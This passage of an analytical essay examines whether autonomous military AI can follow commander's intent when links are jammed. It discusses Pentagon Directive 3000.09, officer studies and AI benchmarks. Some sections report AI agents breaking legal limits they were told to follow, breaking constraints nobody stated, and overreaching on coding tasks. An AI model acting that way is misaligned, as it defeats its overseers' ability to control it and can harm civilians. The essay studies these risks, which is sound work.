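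Lacey's plan would need the longest document of all, and it would also leave the most to the machines' judgment. In one of his examples, a swarm of 10,000 drones with ten targets loses 1,000 drones attacking the first, and software agents travelling with the swarm reassign the rest. Higher-level agents might abandon operations in the Taiwan Strait altogether if losses were heavy and they saw better opportunities elsewhere. All of this would supposedly fall within the commander's intent. But giving up the Taiwan Strait could amount to losing the war, and a government's view of that decision might depend on what its allies had said that morning.

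The document would also have to state moral limits. Lacey notes that earlier war plans did not spell out every moral limit because human commanders "were trusted to make morally correct decisions on lethal force". His AI would pursue its intent without moral restraint unless the staff had written those limits in.

But officers contribute more than knowledge of the rules. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that today no single illegal order can cause catastrophe, partly because the people who would carry it out may use their own judgment in very narrow circumstances. If one document directs the whole force, a ban on illegal attacks gives no protection against whoever controls the document. Torges suggests requiring more than one party to commit the force, or having systems further down the chain of command refuse orders on narrow grounds such as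 illegality, neither of which Lacey proposes.

Reading 20,000 pages at three minutes a page would also take a commander 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. The officer who issued humanity's last order would probably know much of the document only from summaries.

### Why some gaps will remain

Economists and lawyers have studied a similar problem for decades, and *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies their work to machines. An ideal contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. Nobody writes such contracts, even for simple deals. A promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, for example, doesn't say what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop.

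People leave gaps because they cannot think of everything, because drafting takes a lot of work, and because some conditions are hard to describe or verify. All three reasons apply to a military directive. A situation that varies in just twenty yes-or-no ways has more than a million possible versions. Staff officers could group most of them together, but only if they had thought of the twenty questions. Even good drafting cannot fix an instruction that depends on whether the enemy has noticed the river drone, because the drone cannot verify this and would have to guess.

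People sometimes leave gaps in contracts on purpose, expecting to renegotiate later or let a court decide. An AI whose communications are jammed can't ask its commanders to revise its orders or settle what they mean. This is a good argument for writing down more in advance than you would for a human subordinate with a working radio.

But people also rely on terms that nobody wrote. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot whose designers reward it only for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over. A human worker with the same contract walks around the vase, because she knows that breaking it would lose her money, damage her reputation or at least embarrass her. Custom and law supply the terms that her contract leaves out. Officers likewise use years of training and shared norms to interpret a one-paragraph intent.

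Lacey would write the norms down too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider this as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend so heavily on context. The boxes might hold medical equipment that patients will die without, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will make them worse. They conclude that a machine needs some way to consult human norms as situations arise.

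Writing more can make matters worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who showed that rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what is hard to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may neglect creative problem-solving. Similarly, if a drone's instructions put a heavy weight on the number of vehicles it identifies and include no usable measure of concealment, it will tend to fly too close. This is a particular problem for Annett and Giordano's weights, because the aims easiest to express as numbers may not be the ones the commander cares about most.

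Advance instructions can still be useful when they are incomplete, just as people mostly benefit from the incomplete contracts they sign every day. The harm from a gap depends on what the machine can do when its instructions don't cover a situation. Corbett's drone will miss some targets, while Lacey's force could lose a war or commit an atrocity.

### When clauses conflict

Longer documents also create new problems, because clauses that are sensible separately can be impossible to satisfy together. *The Autonomous Battlefield* describes a commander who lets machines strike enemy armour inside a set corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 metres of a hospital or school. Suppose the corridor leads to the brigade's bridge, and a planner adds that no enemy armour may reach the bridge while the trucks are on the west bank. With the link down, a tank is 300 metres from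 a school and four minutes from the bridge. An armed machine would break the school rule by firing and the bridge rule by waiting for a confirmation that cannot arrive.

The machine could have asked if its radio had been working, and it would have held its fire if the extra clause had been left out. The planner can add that the school rule takes priority, but the document will then need an exception for a tank that is shelling the school. Human commanders can face the same problem. At Leyte Gulf in 1944, Admiral William Halsey had written orders both to protect a landing and to destroy the enemy fleet.

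Something similar happens in the documents that AI companies write for their models. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) split OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, into 405 rules. For five pairs of rules, they found a realistic situation in which no response could satisfy both. One pair requires the model to obey local law and to tell the user about anything it leaves out for legal reasons. A local law might require the model to leave something out and forbid it to say so.

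Five conflicts in 405 rules is not many, and OpenAI had already ranked its rules by authority to settle most disputes. An army could do the same. Finding the remaining conflicts is harder. When Xie and colleagues gave a model the whole text and asked for contradictions, in two set-ups, it reported 25, but none was a real contradiction. Their own method succeeded by sorting the rules into small groups and requiring a concrete situation for each alleged conflict. Sorting mattered because 405 rules make over 80,000 pairs. A 20,000-page intent with one rule per page would make about 200 million pairs, and some conflicts appear only when three rules are considered together.

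### Letting the model fill the gaps

Supporters of long documents can reply that the robot with the boxes had only its reward to guide it, whereas a modern language model was trained on a great deal of writing about vases, schools and the law of war. A model given a long statement of intent may therefore apply the spirit of the document to cases it doesn't mention.

Some evidence supports this view. Anthropic reports on its Alignment Science Blog that training models on documents reflecting its written principles for Claude, and on examples of good answers to difficult questions, reduced misbehaviour in tests unlike the training material. Varied practice environments also helped. So what a model learns from a long text can affect how it acts in unfamiliar situations, but the tests measured whether the model behaved badly, which is easier to define than whether it understood a brigade commander's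 plan.

But filling gaps requires inference, which the written document was supposed to reduce. Two models can also read the same text differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three leading models OpenAI's full specification and asked them to judge whether various responses complied with it. Any two agreed about 70 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the three together scored 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from how they interpreted the principles. Newer models may agree more often, and human lawyers disagree about documents too. Still, a commander who assumes a directive has only one reading could be surprised by how a model interprets it.

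A model may also understand a written limit and ignore it. In *Frontier agents don’t comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation tested AI agents in simulated businesses, with instructions that would lead the agents to break European law. When the researchers added the text of the law and worked examples of the breaches, average compliance rose only from 31 to 44 percent, and the best model reached about 70 percent. The agents had instructions both to do something illegal and to obey the law, so the experiment mainly shows which kind of instruction they tend to follow. That is worrying for a long directive, where the mission is likely to be specific and urgent while the prohibition may be a general rule hundreds of pages away.

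It would be safer to use the model's reading ability before launch, while the commander can still answer questions. At midnight, for example, the radio still works, and the commander could easily answer a question about the ford. The model could look for missing cases and contradictory clauses, as Xie and colleagues' model did for about $56, and a human could decide what to do about each one. The model would not find everything, and the drone would still have to infer the rest.

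## The view that a human link must be kept or the machine must stop

A drone that has to infer what its orders leave out may get it wrong, and headquarters won't know while the link is down. Some writers would therefore require an armed machine to stop, rather than use its own discretion, whenever it loses its link to a person who can overrule it. Schwencke calls this link a tether. The practical reasons for requiring one deserve as much attention as the moral ones.

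### The practical case for a tether

A human link lets somebody catch a mistake before the machine repeats it. Suppose an armed machine makes 100 decisions about whether to fire, each with a 1 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 63 percent. A supervisor who catches nine errors in ten reduces the chance of an uncaught error to just under 10 percent. These figures are invented, and a tired supervisor watching a fast machine might catch far fewer errors.

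A machine's errors are unlikely to be independent. A drone that mistakes a bus full of refugees for an army lorry will probably keep making the same mistake, and so will every other drone running the same software. A supervisor who notices the first case can stop all of them. If the link is down, the error continues until the drones run out of fuel or ammunition.

A lieutenant who loses contact with headquarters usually has other people nearby. The sergeant may object to an order, or the driver may point out that the lorry has children in it. A drone on its own has no such check, so the link matters more for a drone than for a lieutenant.

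Annett and Giordano (2025) argue in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* that current systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent" or judge the moral weight of the consequences. They conclude that people at every level must be able to start, monitor, redirect or end what a system does. Software that gathers intelligence or classifies sensor data could have more latitude, but designating and attacking a target would need immediate human evaluation and approval. Supervisors in the field would stay in real-time contact and be able to override the system. Annett and Giordano accept that this causes some delay, and argue that the delay allows for better judgment.

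They do not discuss jamming, but if approval must be immediate and the link is down, the machine cannot attack.

Their claim about intent is weaker than it looks because the two book chapters they cite for it date from 2020, and AI systems have become much better at following written instructions since then. Their position is also in some tension with their 2026 proposal for constraints and weights, in which they complained that approving each strike involves the human too late.

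To support keeping a human link, a commander need only believe that nobody can yet say how often a particular machine will misread intent on a particular mission. This is a weaker claim than that machines can never interpret intent. A supporter of the link would put the burden of proof on whoever wants the machine to operate without it.

### Doubts about mission command for people

Supporters of a mandatory human link can also question the model that machines are supposed to copy. In *The Trouble with Mission Command* (2017), Andrew Hill and Heath Niemi argued that the American military over-prescribes mission command even for humans. They proposed "flexive command", in which commanders centralise or delegate as the situation requires.

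The traditional argument for delegation is that the person on the spot knows more than the general. This was usually true when news travelled by horse, but is less reliably true of a drone whose video goes straight to headquarters. If a drone at a ford films some vehicles, the brigade staff can see the same video and may also know that refugees left a nearby town an hour ago.

The U.S. Army's doctrine allows tight control when trust is low or a task is legally or ethically ambiguous, and both will often be true of an armed machine. An officer who refuses to let one act alone could therefore be following mission command doctrine.

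This criticism is least useful when the enemy starts jamming communications. Headquarters then loses the pictures as well as the ability to give orders, and the subordinate on the spot once again knows more. Central control may well be better when it is available, but that doesn't settle what a commander should do without it. Supporters of a mandatory human link still have to show that a machine acting alone is worse than one doing nothing.

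### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, reads the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons as requiring a human to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, "which can then operate autonomously". Still, people sometimes describe American policy as if it already required a human link to be kept. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop".

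The text supports the second reading. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, distinguishes weapons by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon should engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but tanks in general do not. An armed version of the river drone would be semi-autonomous if the commander sent it after a column that scouts had just reported, but autonomous if the commander told it to destroy any armour it found.

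Designers of both kinds must leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the Pentagon has never made clear what level is appropriate or who decides.

Another clause, which also covers both kinds, comes closer to commander's intent. Weapons must complete their engagements within time, area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A weapon that cannot must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". For autonomous weapons that need a senior review, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design meets this requirement before formal development begins. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original directive in 2012, concludes in *Noteworthy* that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons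 that are unbounded in time and geography.

Losing the link does not trigger this clause. An autonomous weapon may keep attacking without communications as long as it stays within its limits. If it can't finish within them while its communications are jammed, it has to end the engagement because it cannot ask an operator for input. The clause also requires much less of the machine than mission command would, since a weapon can stay within a set area and time without understanding why its commander chose them.

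The 2023 directive has no clause on lost communications. It mentions jamming and "communications degradation" only in its definition of failure, as possible causes. The previous version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), had such a clause for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. Designers had to make sure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon did not "autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised operator had not already selected. The weapon could still attack targets an operator had chosen, so the clause did not require it to stop.

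Dropping the clause probably changed less than it might seem. Under the 2023 directive, a weapon that started choosing its own targets when jammed would need senior review unless it was exempt, because it would have an autonomous mode. The 2012 directive would also have required senior approval for a weapon designed to violate the clause. But the old directive plainly stated what engineers had to do about lost communications, and now they have to work it out from the definitions.

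One exemption from senior review covers operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against equipment such as incoming missiles. These weapons must be designed so that operators can intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Scharre points out that the 2012 directive required them to be in the same place as people, who could shut them down by hand. Since 2023, the operator may supervise over a network. An enemy who jams the network may therefore stop the operator from intervening, and the Pentagon gives no separate instruction for that case.

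Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms or cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the original river drone or the cyber agents that Nichols wants to start with. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the terms. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides what to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This matters for a tether because a drone may have a perfect link to an operator who only approves targets that other software picked.

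The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, and Scharre notes that any one of the reviewing officials can now request a waiver. Under a waiver, the limits on time and area still apply, but senior officials are not required to check them. Human Rights Watch cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through the review.

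Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reported on a congressional watchdog's survey of military AI projects, including weapons that recognise targets. Officials said that projects did not always adhere closely to the department's guidelines. These are its wider AI guidelines, so the finding does not show that anyone has fielded a weapon in breach of Directive 3000.09.

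### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The aim is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

The White House defines the chain of command as a succession of individuals, which suggests that authority must lie with people, but it does not say they must be in contact with the machine. Its definition of controllability better supports requiring a human link. Under that definition, a system is controllable if people can "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". Nobody can do either with a machine that is completely cut off, and the White House wants national security agencies to adopt only AI designed to be controllable.

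But the same memorandum calls for AI to be robust, meaning that it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions. A machine that stops whenever it loses its link would do badly by that standard. Agencies must also ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that American personnel depend on. A strict rule to stop would let any adversary with a good enough jammer disable the system. The officials rewriting the directive will have to decide which of these demands to relax when the link fails.

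The words about the chain of command may also concern companies more than machines. The memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, subject to limited waivers. Months earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Pentagon took coercive measures against Anthropic after the company refused to remove contract safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. If the main worry is a vendor overruling an officer, a new directive could address it without covering drones that no officer can reach.

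Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgment (Gallego, 2026). He valued the existing procedures partly because they keep weapons within geographic limits and let people stop their use. His office said he also wanted to know how the Pentagon would protect American troops, allied forces and civilians in host nations.

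Gallego's concern is reasonable, since the new directive must be consistent with a policy of removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". But that policy also calls for rigorous testing, and he was objecting to what a rewrite might do before anyone had published one. The safeguards he was defending also require much less than keeping a human link.

The deadline passed on 3 September 2026. That week, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate* was still arguing that the new version should favour building human control into the systems over refining definitions. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to its policy. Preparations for the new Autonomous Warfare Command have continued, and Vincent reported that the project team was due to direct the services on career fields for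 robotics by 4 December. The Pentagon may therefore be organising the people who will work with these machines before deciding how much the machines may do on their own.

The Senate committee's plan to put the review process into law would make the safeguards harder to remove, because a defence secretary can replace a directive but not a statute. The bill's standards for human judgment would determine whether the law required anything like a human link. If Congress required only "appropriate levels" of judgment, it would give legal force to a phrase whose meaning is still unclear.

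### What a jammer could do to a tethered force

The obvious objection to requiring a human link is that an enemy can cut it. Goncharuk (2025), in *Chasing True AI Autonomy*, warns that Western systems will "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord". He wants machines that can perceive, decide and act without GPS, outside data or human supervision, and says that Russia and China are already fielding increasingly autonomous systems. American policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes operations with degraded or denied communications as an expected use for them.

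A rule to stop would make jamming much more valuable. An enemy normally has to find and destroy drones one at a time, but a transmitter that breaks their links could halt every drone in range at once. The enemy could also choose when to do this. Suppose the brigade at the river relies on armed drones to protect the bridge. Jamming begins at two in the morning and the drones stop, so the brigade has already lost its defences when the tanks arrive an hour later.

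Better links would help. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. However, a cable limits a drone's range and can snag or break, so it would not work for a swarm crossing an ocean. With a radio link, an enemy who learns to imitate the operator's commands can also send false ones.

Supporters of a tether can fairly reply that jamming helps the enemy under either rule. It can paralyse a force whose drones stop when they lose contact, but it also lets the enemy choose when and in what conditions drones that carry on will act unsupervised. The enemy can cut off the supervisor and show the drones a convincing decoy, or drive its tanks close to a column of refugees. Which rule is worse depends on how easily the enemy can fool the machines and how much the force loses when they stop.

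Goncharuk also groups together abilities that a commander could separate. A drone can navigate without GPS, avoid obstacles and carry its recordings home without authority to choose a target. A human link could be required only for the use of force, so that a machine that lost the link would stop attacking but keep flying and watching. The enemy would then gain less from jamming, though the brigade would still have nothing in the air to stop the tanks.

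A limited tether works worst when a machine has to use force to survive. If a crewed warship loses its network during a missile attack, the crew can still operate or shut down its automatic defences by hand, but an uncrewed vessel has nobody on board to do this. The 2023 directive lets the Pentagon arm such a vessel with operator-supervised autonomous missile defences without a senior review. If jamming cut off the operator during a missile attack, a strict tether would switch those defences off.

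## Whether machines misread intent more often than officers do

People who want a machine to stop when its link fails usually assume that it would otherwise misread its commander's intent too often. The acceptable error rate depends on the alternative, which for many of these jobs is an officer. Armies have surprisingly little data on how well officers read intent, but the most useful American study suggests that they do it poorly.

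### Shattuck's study of company commanders

In the 1990s Lawrence Shattuck ran an exercise with four active-duty U.S. Army battalions: two of armour, one of mechanised infantry and one cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commanders and their staffs had a week to write battalion orders, including a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then spent another week writing their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew that the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

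An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not carry out their own missions but could still serve the battalion commander's wider aim. In the other, the companies finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide them. The battalion commanders first said how they expected their company commanders to respond. The company commanders then gave their answers, and the battalion commanders judged whether the two matched.

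Sixteen company commanders had two reports each, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders counted 17 of these (53 percent) as matches, but six of the 17 look doubtful. In three, the company commander had misunderstood the situation and reached the right decision by luck. In the other three, the battalion commander accepted a decision substantially different from his own because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding these six leaves 11 matches, or 34 percent of all episodes.

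The lower figure probably understates how well the officers read intent. It is fair to remove the three cases where an officer matched the intent by luck, because he had not read it. But mission command leaves the method to the subordinate, and a commander who thinks a different plan serves his purpose may well be right. Keeping the three "right lines" cases gives 14 matches out of 32, or 44 percent.

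The officers who matched their commander began by working out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the battalion's procedures and its statement of intent, and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The officers who failed generally did not mention the intent. One wanted to move his company when there was no time, and the enemy would have hit it in the flank on the way. A few refused to act without more information. Others did not use the reports they had received on enemy units, or stuck to their assigned mission when events in a neighbouring area had put the whole battalion's aim at risk. Some battalion and company commanders also meant different things by standard terms such as "delay".

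Only some of these failures come from misreading intent. The officer who exposed his flank may have known exactly what his commander wanted but been bad at tactics. The study measures whether a subordinate does what the commander would want done, which depends on skill as well as understanding. Commanders care about that too, but a machine with better tactics could outscore the officers without understanding intent any better.

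The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck saw no link between time served together and success. This counts against the idea that shared experience lets people work from a short paragraph of intent, though sixteen officers are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The back-briefs did not prevent the mismatches either, perhaps because the officers had briefed a plan that the situation reports then disrupted.

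The sample is small. Even if all 32 decisions were independent, which they were not, 11 matches would be compatible with a true match rate from about 20 to 52 percent. The exercise also took place in garrison, where nobody was under fire or short of sleep, and the Army has rewritten its doctrine several times since. I would treat the study as good evidence that officers often misjudge what their commander wants, but would not rely on it for the exact rate.

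### How commanders write intent, and whether practice helps

The people who write the orders are partly to blame when intent is misread. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements and found that they ran from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Many did not follow the Army's guidance on content and structure, according to Holder (2017), in *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context*, a report for the Army Research Laboratory.

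Shattuck gives an example from the National Training Center, the Army's desert training ground in California. A brigade commander who took pride in his intent statements wrote a long one that mostly told each unit what to do. At a later briefing, a battalion commander asked him to clarify his battalion's mission. The brigade commander, rather frustrated, told him to do one particular job, because otherwise another task force could not get through. This spoken answer, which an AI given only the document would have missed, was a much better statement of intent than the written one.

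Holder also describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues that compared intent statements prescribing particular courses of action with statements setting priorities among things like risk and cost. The statements that set priorities led to better shared interpretation and better adaptation. A brigade commander could apply this finding to a drone as easily as to a lieutenant, by adding a sentence on whether a fast warning matters more than staying hidden. A 2002 Australian study by Murphy found that results varied between scenarios, and even between teams within a scenario, so any single success rate for officers depends partly on which scenarios and teams the researchers chose.

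Later research suggests that people can improve with practice. In *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion* (2014), Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani tested a folding card that helps a company commander talk through "what if" questions with subordinates. They tried it on 166 soldiers in 49 teams. After 45 to 75 minutes of discussion, subordinates' questionnaire answers were significantly closer to their leader's than before, and 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about the leader's intent.

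The study had no comparison group, and some of the teams were strangers, one of whom played the commander. Agreeing on a questionnaire is also easier than making the right decision when a plan fails. But the "what if" questions take only an hour, and a commander could ask a language model the same questions before a mission.

### The Charge of the Light Brigade

Even a competent officer with a clearly stated purpose can misread an order if the commander who gave it was looking at different ground. At Balaclava on 25 October 1854, the British commander, Lord Raglan, saw from a height overlooking the battlefield that the Russians were preparing to remove guns they had captured from redoubts on a nearby ridge. He ordered his cavalry to advance rapidly to the front and "try to prevent the enemy carrying away the guns".

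Lord Lucan, who commanded the cavalry, could not see the guns on the ridge from the valley below. When he asked which guns the order meant, the messenger, Captain Louis Nolan, apparently waved an arm towards the far end of the valley, where there was a Russian battery. The Light Brigade, more than 600 horsemen, charged the battery under fire from three sides. More than 100 of them died.

Historians still argue about how much to blame Raglan's wording, Nolan's temper and Lucan's failure to press the question. One disaster cannot show how often such mistakes happen. But an order can be misread whenever the sender and receiver have different views of the battlefield, as a drone and its headquarters nearly always will. Suppose the brigade tells its drone to watch "the bridge", and the enemy then lays a pontoon bridge two kilometres upstream. The drone's camera now shows two bridges, but the commander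 knows of only one and does not know that the order has become ambiguous.

### An early scale for robots

In 2017, Holder set out seven types of intent behaviour that the Army might want from a robot taking spoken orders. In the simplest, the robot goes to a waypoint and watches. The next types require it to resolve vague references ("near the parked car"), apply conditions such as "covertly", turn a goal into its own tasks, adapt when the situation changes, and take input from several people. In the most advanced, it works towards an end state for long periods without regular human input.

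The drone at the river would need most of the abilities on the scale. These include recognising that armour heading for the ford has changed its task (the fifth type) and managing without human input for hours (the seventh). Lucan failed at the second type, which is one of the easiest, though Holder allowed that the order of difficulty might change in practice.

The scale is now mainly of historical interest. Holder expected many of these behaviours to depend on prepared knowledge bases that listed what counts as a threat or where to look for one. A modern language model has absorbed much of that knowledge in training, so researchers tend to ask whether it uses that knowledge without being told to.

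### Whether models infer what nobody said

The closest military test is *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of the staff work that comes before a plan. It gave 20 models ten invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents. The models had to write the brief a staff would produce before proposing any course of action, covering tasks, limits, assumptions and risks. Military planners wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements, which another model used to grade the briefs.

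The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62 percent of the items right. Across the models, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that involved combining several facts, and 33 percent of those that called for a judgment not found in any document. The models did fairly well at setting out the mission and intent of higher headquarters (66 percent) but badly at identifying what the commander would still need to know (31 percent).

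In one scenario, an American force is protecting Cuban civilians while its headquarters also plans to overthrow the government if the president orders it. To write a good brief, the writer has to notice that these two aims conflict and keep them separate. Given this scenario, Claude Opus 5 listed the regime's weaknesses and separately recommended publishing evidence of killings. It never explained how protecting civilians would weaken the regime, which was the idea behind the commander's approach. This omission resembles that of the company commanders who had the enemy reports but did not use them.

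At least 60 percent of the missed requirements were omissions, and only about 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. But the drone at the river could fail its brigade completely just by leaving out a warning. The models also made three to five of the mistakes on the planners' list in each brief, often by treating an unconfirmed report as fact. More reasoning time changed the scores very little. The content filter on one model, Claude Fable 5.1, cut off nine of its briefs mid-sentence, including every one it wrote for one of the crises.

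Tests of everyday tasks gave similar results. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models in a simulated phone on 205 requests with unstated requirements. For example, a user who asks to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose the only copy of an active project. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48 percent of scenarios and met 73 percent of the individual requirements on average. In partial failures, agents often acted on what they saw at the start without looking further, although the phone usually held the missing information. Newer models were not reliably better, since GPT-5 scored 45 percent and its successor, GPT-5.1, scored 21 percent.

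Agents do better when they can also ask. In *π-Bench* (2026), nine models worked through linked office tasks for five simulated users, including a pharmacist and a law trainee. The best model, GPT-5.4, dealt with 67 percent of the users' unstated wishes by inferring them or asking a relevant question. Earlier sessions with the same user helped in later tasks. If this carries over to the military, commanders would have good reason to train with one system for months, though Shattuck found no such benefit among his officers.

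Some of this may improve with time. *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (2025) tested whether models answered consistently when a request was reworded and differently when its meaning changed. Larger models usually did better, but the gains were uneven and often modest. The models in MA-Bench are much more advanced than the five in that study, but they still lost most of the marks for inference.

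### Whether agents notice gaps and ask

Some information cannot be inferred, however capable the agent. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, distinguishes between details that an agent could infer from the user's past behaviour and details it can get only by asking, such as the circumstances of a particular occasion. In the river example, a model that had read the commander's previous orders might work out that he would accept losing a drone to save a convoy. But to learn that another unit had reserved the airspace over the ford for artillery that night, it would have to ask before the jamming began.

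Agents often fail to ask when they should. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) took 48 computer tasks and made six incomplete versions of each, in which the goal, the context or a constraint was either ambiguous or missing. It tested five models in four harnesses, the software that manages a model's context and tools, over 20,160 runs. Agents succeeded in 76.5 percent of runs with full instructions, 25 percent when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5 percent when it was missing.

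The last figure understates how well the agents did, because an agent that sensibly stopped to ask for the goal got no reply, and the researchers counted its task as unfinished. Huang and colleagues estimate that complete answers would have raised success from 12.5 to 36.6 percent. That is still far below 76.5 percent because many agents never asked. Averaged over the incomplete versions, agents asked in about 27 percent of runs in one harness (the software around the model) and in only 9 to 11 percent in the other three. A commander choosing an AI agent would therefore need to evaluate the harness as well as the model.

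The results were more worrying when constraints were missing. Agents finished 77.5 percent of these tasks, slightly more than with full instructions, but they broke the original constraints in every task they finished. This is a harsh test, since an officer would also struggle to obey a rule nobody had mentioned. When the constraint was present but ambiguous, agents complied in 47 percent of runs, although the other runs may include some in which the agent understood the limit and crossed it. The agents seldom asked about limits, and a commander who saw only that the job was done would have had no hint of a problem.

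Lucan's difficulty with the guns has a close parallel in software maintenance. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they identified the target. Some used phrases such as "the old one" when several things fitted the description. In 56 to 68 percent of the runs in which an agent acted, depending on the system, it changed something the user had not meant or went further than the job required. That figure includes overreach as well as misreading, so the share of pure misreadings is lower. Vague targets did the most to make agents act on the wrong thing. Signs that a mistake would affect a shared, live system did little to stop them from acting.

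Whether a model asks for missing information also depends on the task and on what its instructions say about the user. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed information from long tasks and gave five models a simulated user who could supply it. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of runs on one set of tasks, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked in a set of software repairs. Asking clearly helped. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47 percent of one set without the simulated user and 78 percent with it, counting a task as solved if any of three attempts worked.

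Pu and colleagues then told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that a supervisor was sitting beside it waiting for questions or that the user was a busy executive. Its questions fell from 266 with the supervisor to 124 with the executive over 300 runs, and it gained less from asking. A commander could easily discourage questions by accident in the same way. The U.S. Army tells officers to act when they are unsure whether to call or act, and a model given the same instruction might skip questions it ought to ask before launch.

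Telling a model to ask more questions is not enough. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompting made models either question every request or ask things too vague to recover the missing information. They propose training models with a reward that depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer. When jamming is expected, designers should probably prefer a model that asks too many questions, since these would be a minor nuisance before contact is lost, while asking too few could be disastrous afterward.

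### Wargames and a board game

Few wargames score an AI against what a particular commander wanted, which makes it hard to use them to compare machines with officers. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 that used GPT-4o. In one, a team asked the model for a plan, and the plan it produced ignored limits on resources. The players discovered the flaw half an hour into the game, and one of them still deferred to the machine because it had "said it was okay".

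In the other exercise, students drafted American policy after a Chinese cyber-attack. They left out Taiwan, and the model did not prompt them to consider it. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI cannot make the kind of inference that an unprecedented situation requires. The example does not support so strong a claim, because the students missed Taiwan too. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that the evidence is anecdotal, and the model was old when they published. The first exercise is better evidence of a different problem, that people may stop checking whether a machine's plan serves their purpose.

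A small study of the board game Risk, *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), comes closer to Shattuck's design. In it, 18 players described their commander's intent in ordinary language, and an AI system planned full turns for them. The system sometimes followed the stated strategy, sometimes played only to win, and sometimes deliberately worked against the player. The players then rated on a seven-point scale how well the plan matched what they wanted. Unlike most benchmarks, the study had the advantage that the people who gave the intent also judged the result. But the players did not record their own plans first. Shattuck's battalion commanders did, and they still accepted three decisions that differed substantially from theirs, so players without a recorded plan are likely to be even more generous in their ratings.

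### Why the two sets of figures cannot be compared

The results for officers and machines look easy to line up, and it would be a mistake to do so.

| Who was tested | What counted as success | Result | Who set the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 company commanders | The decision matched what their commander expected | 34 to 53% | Their own commander |
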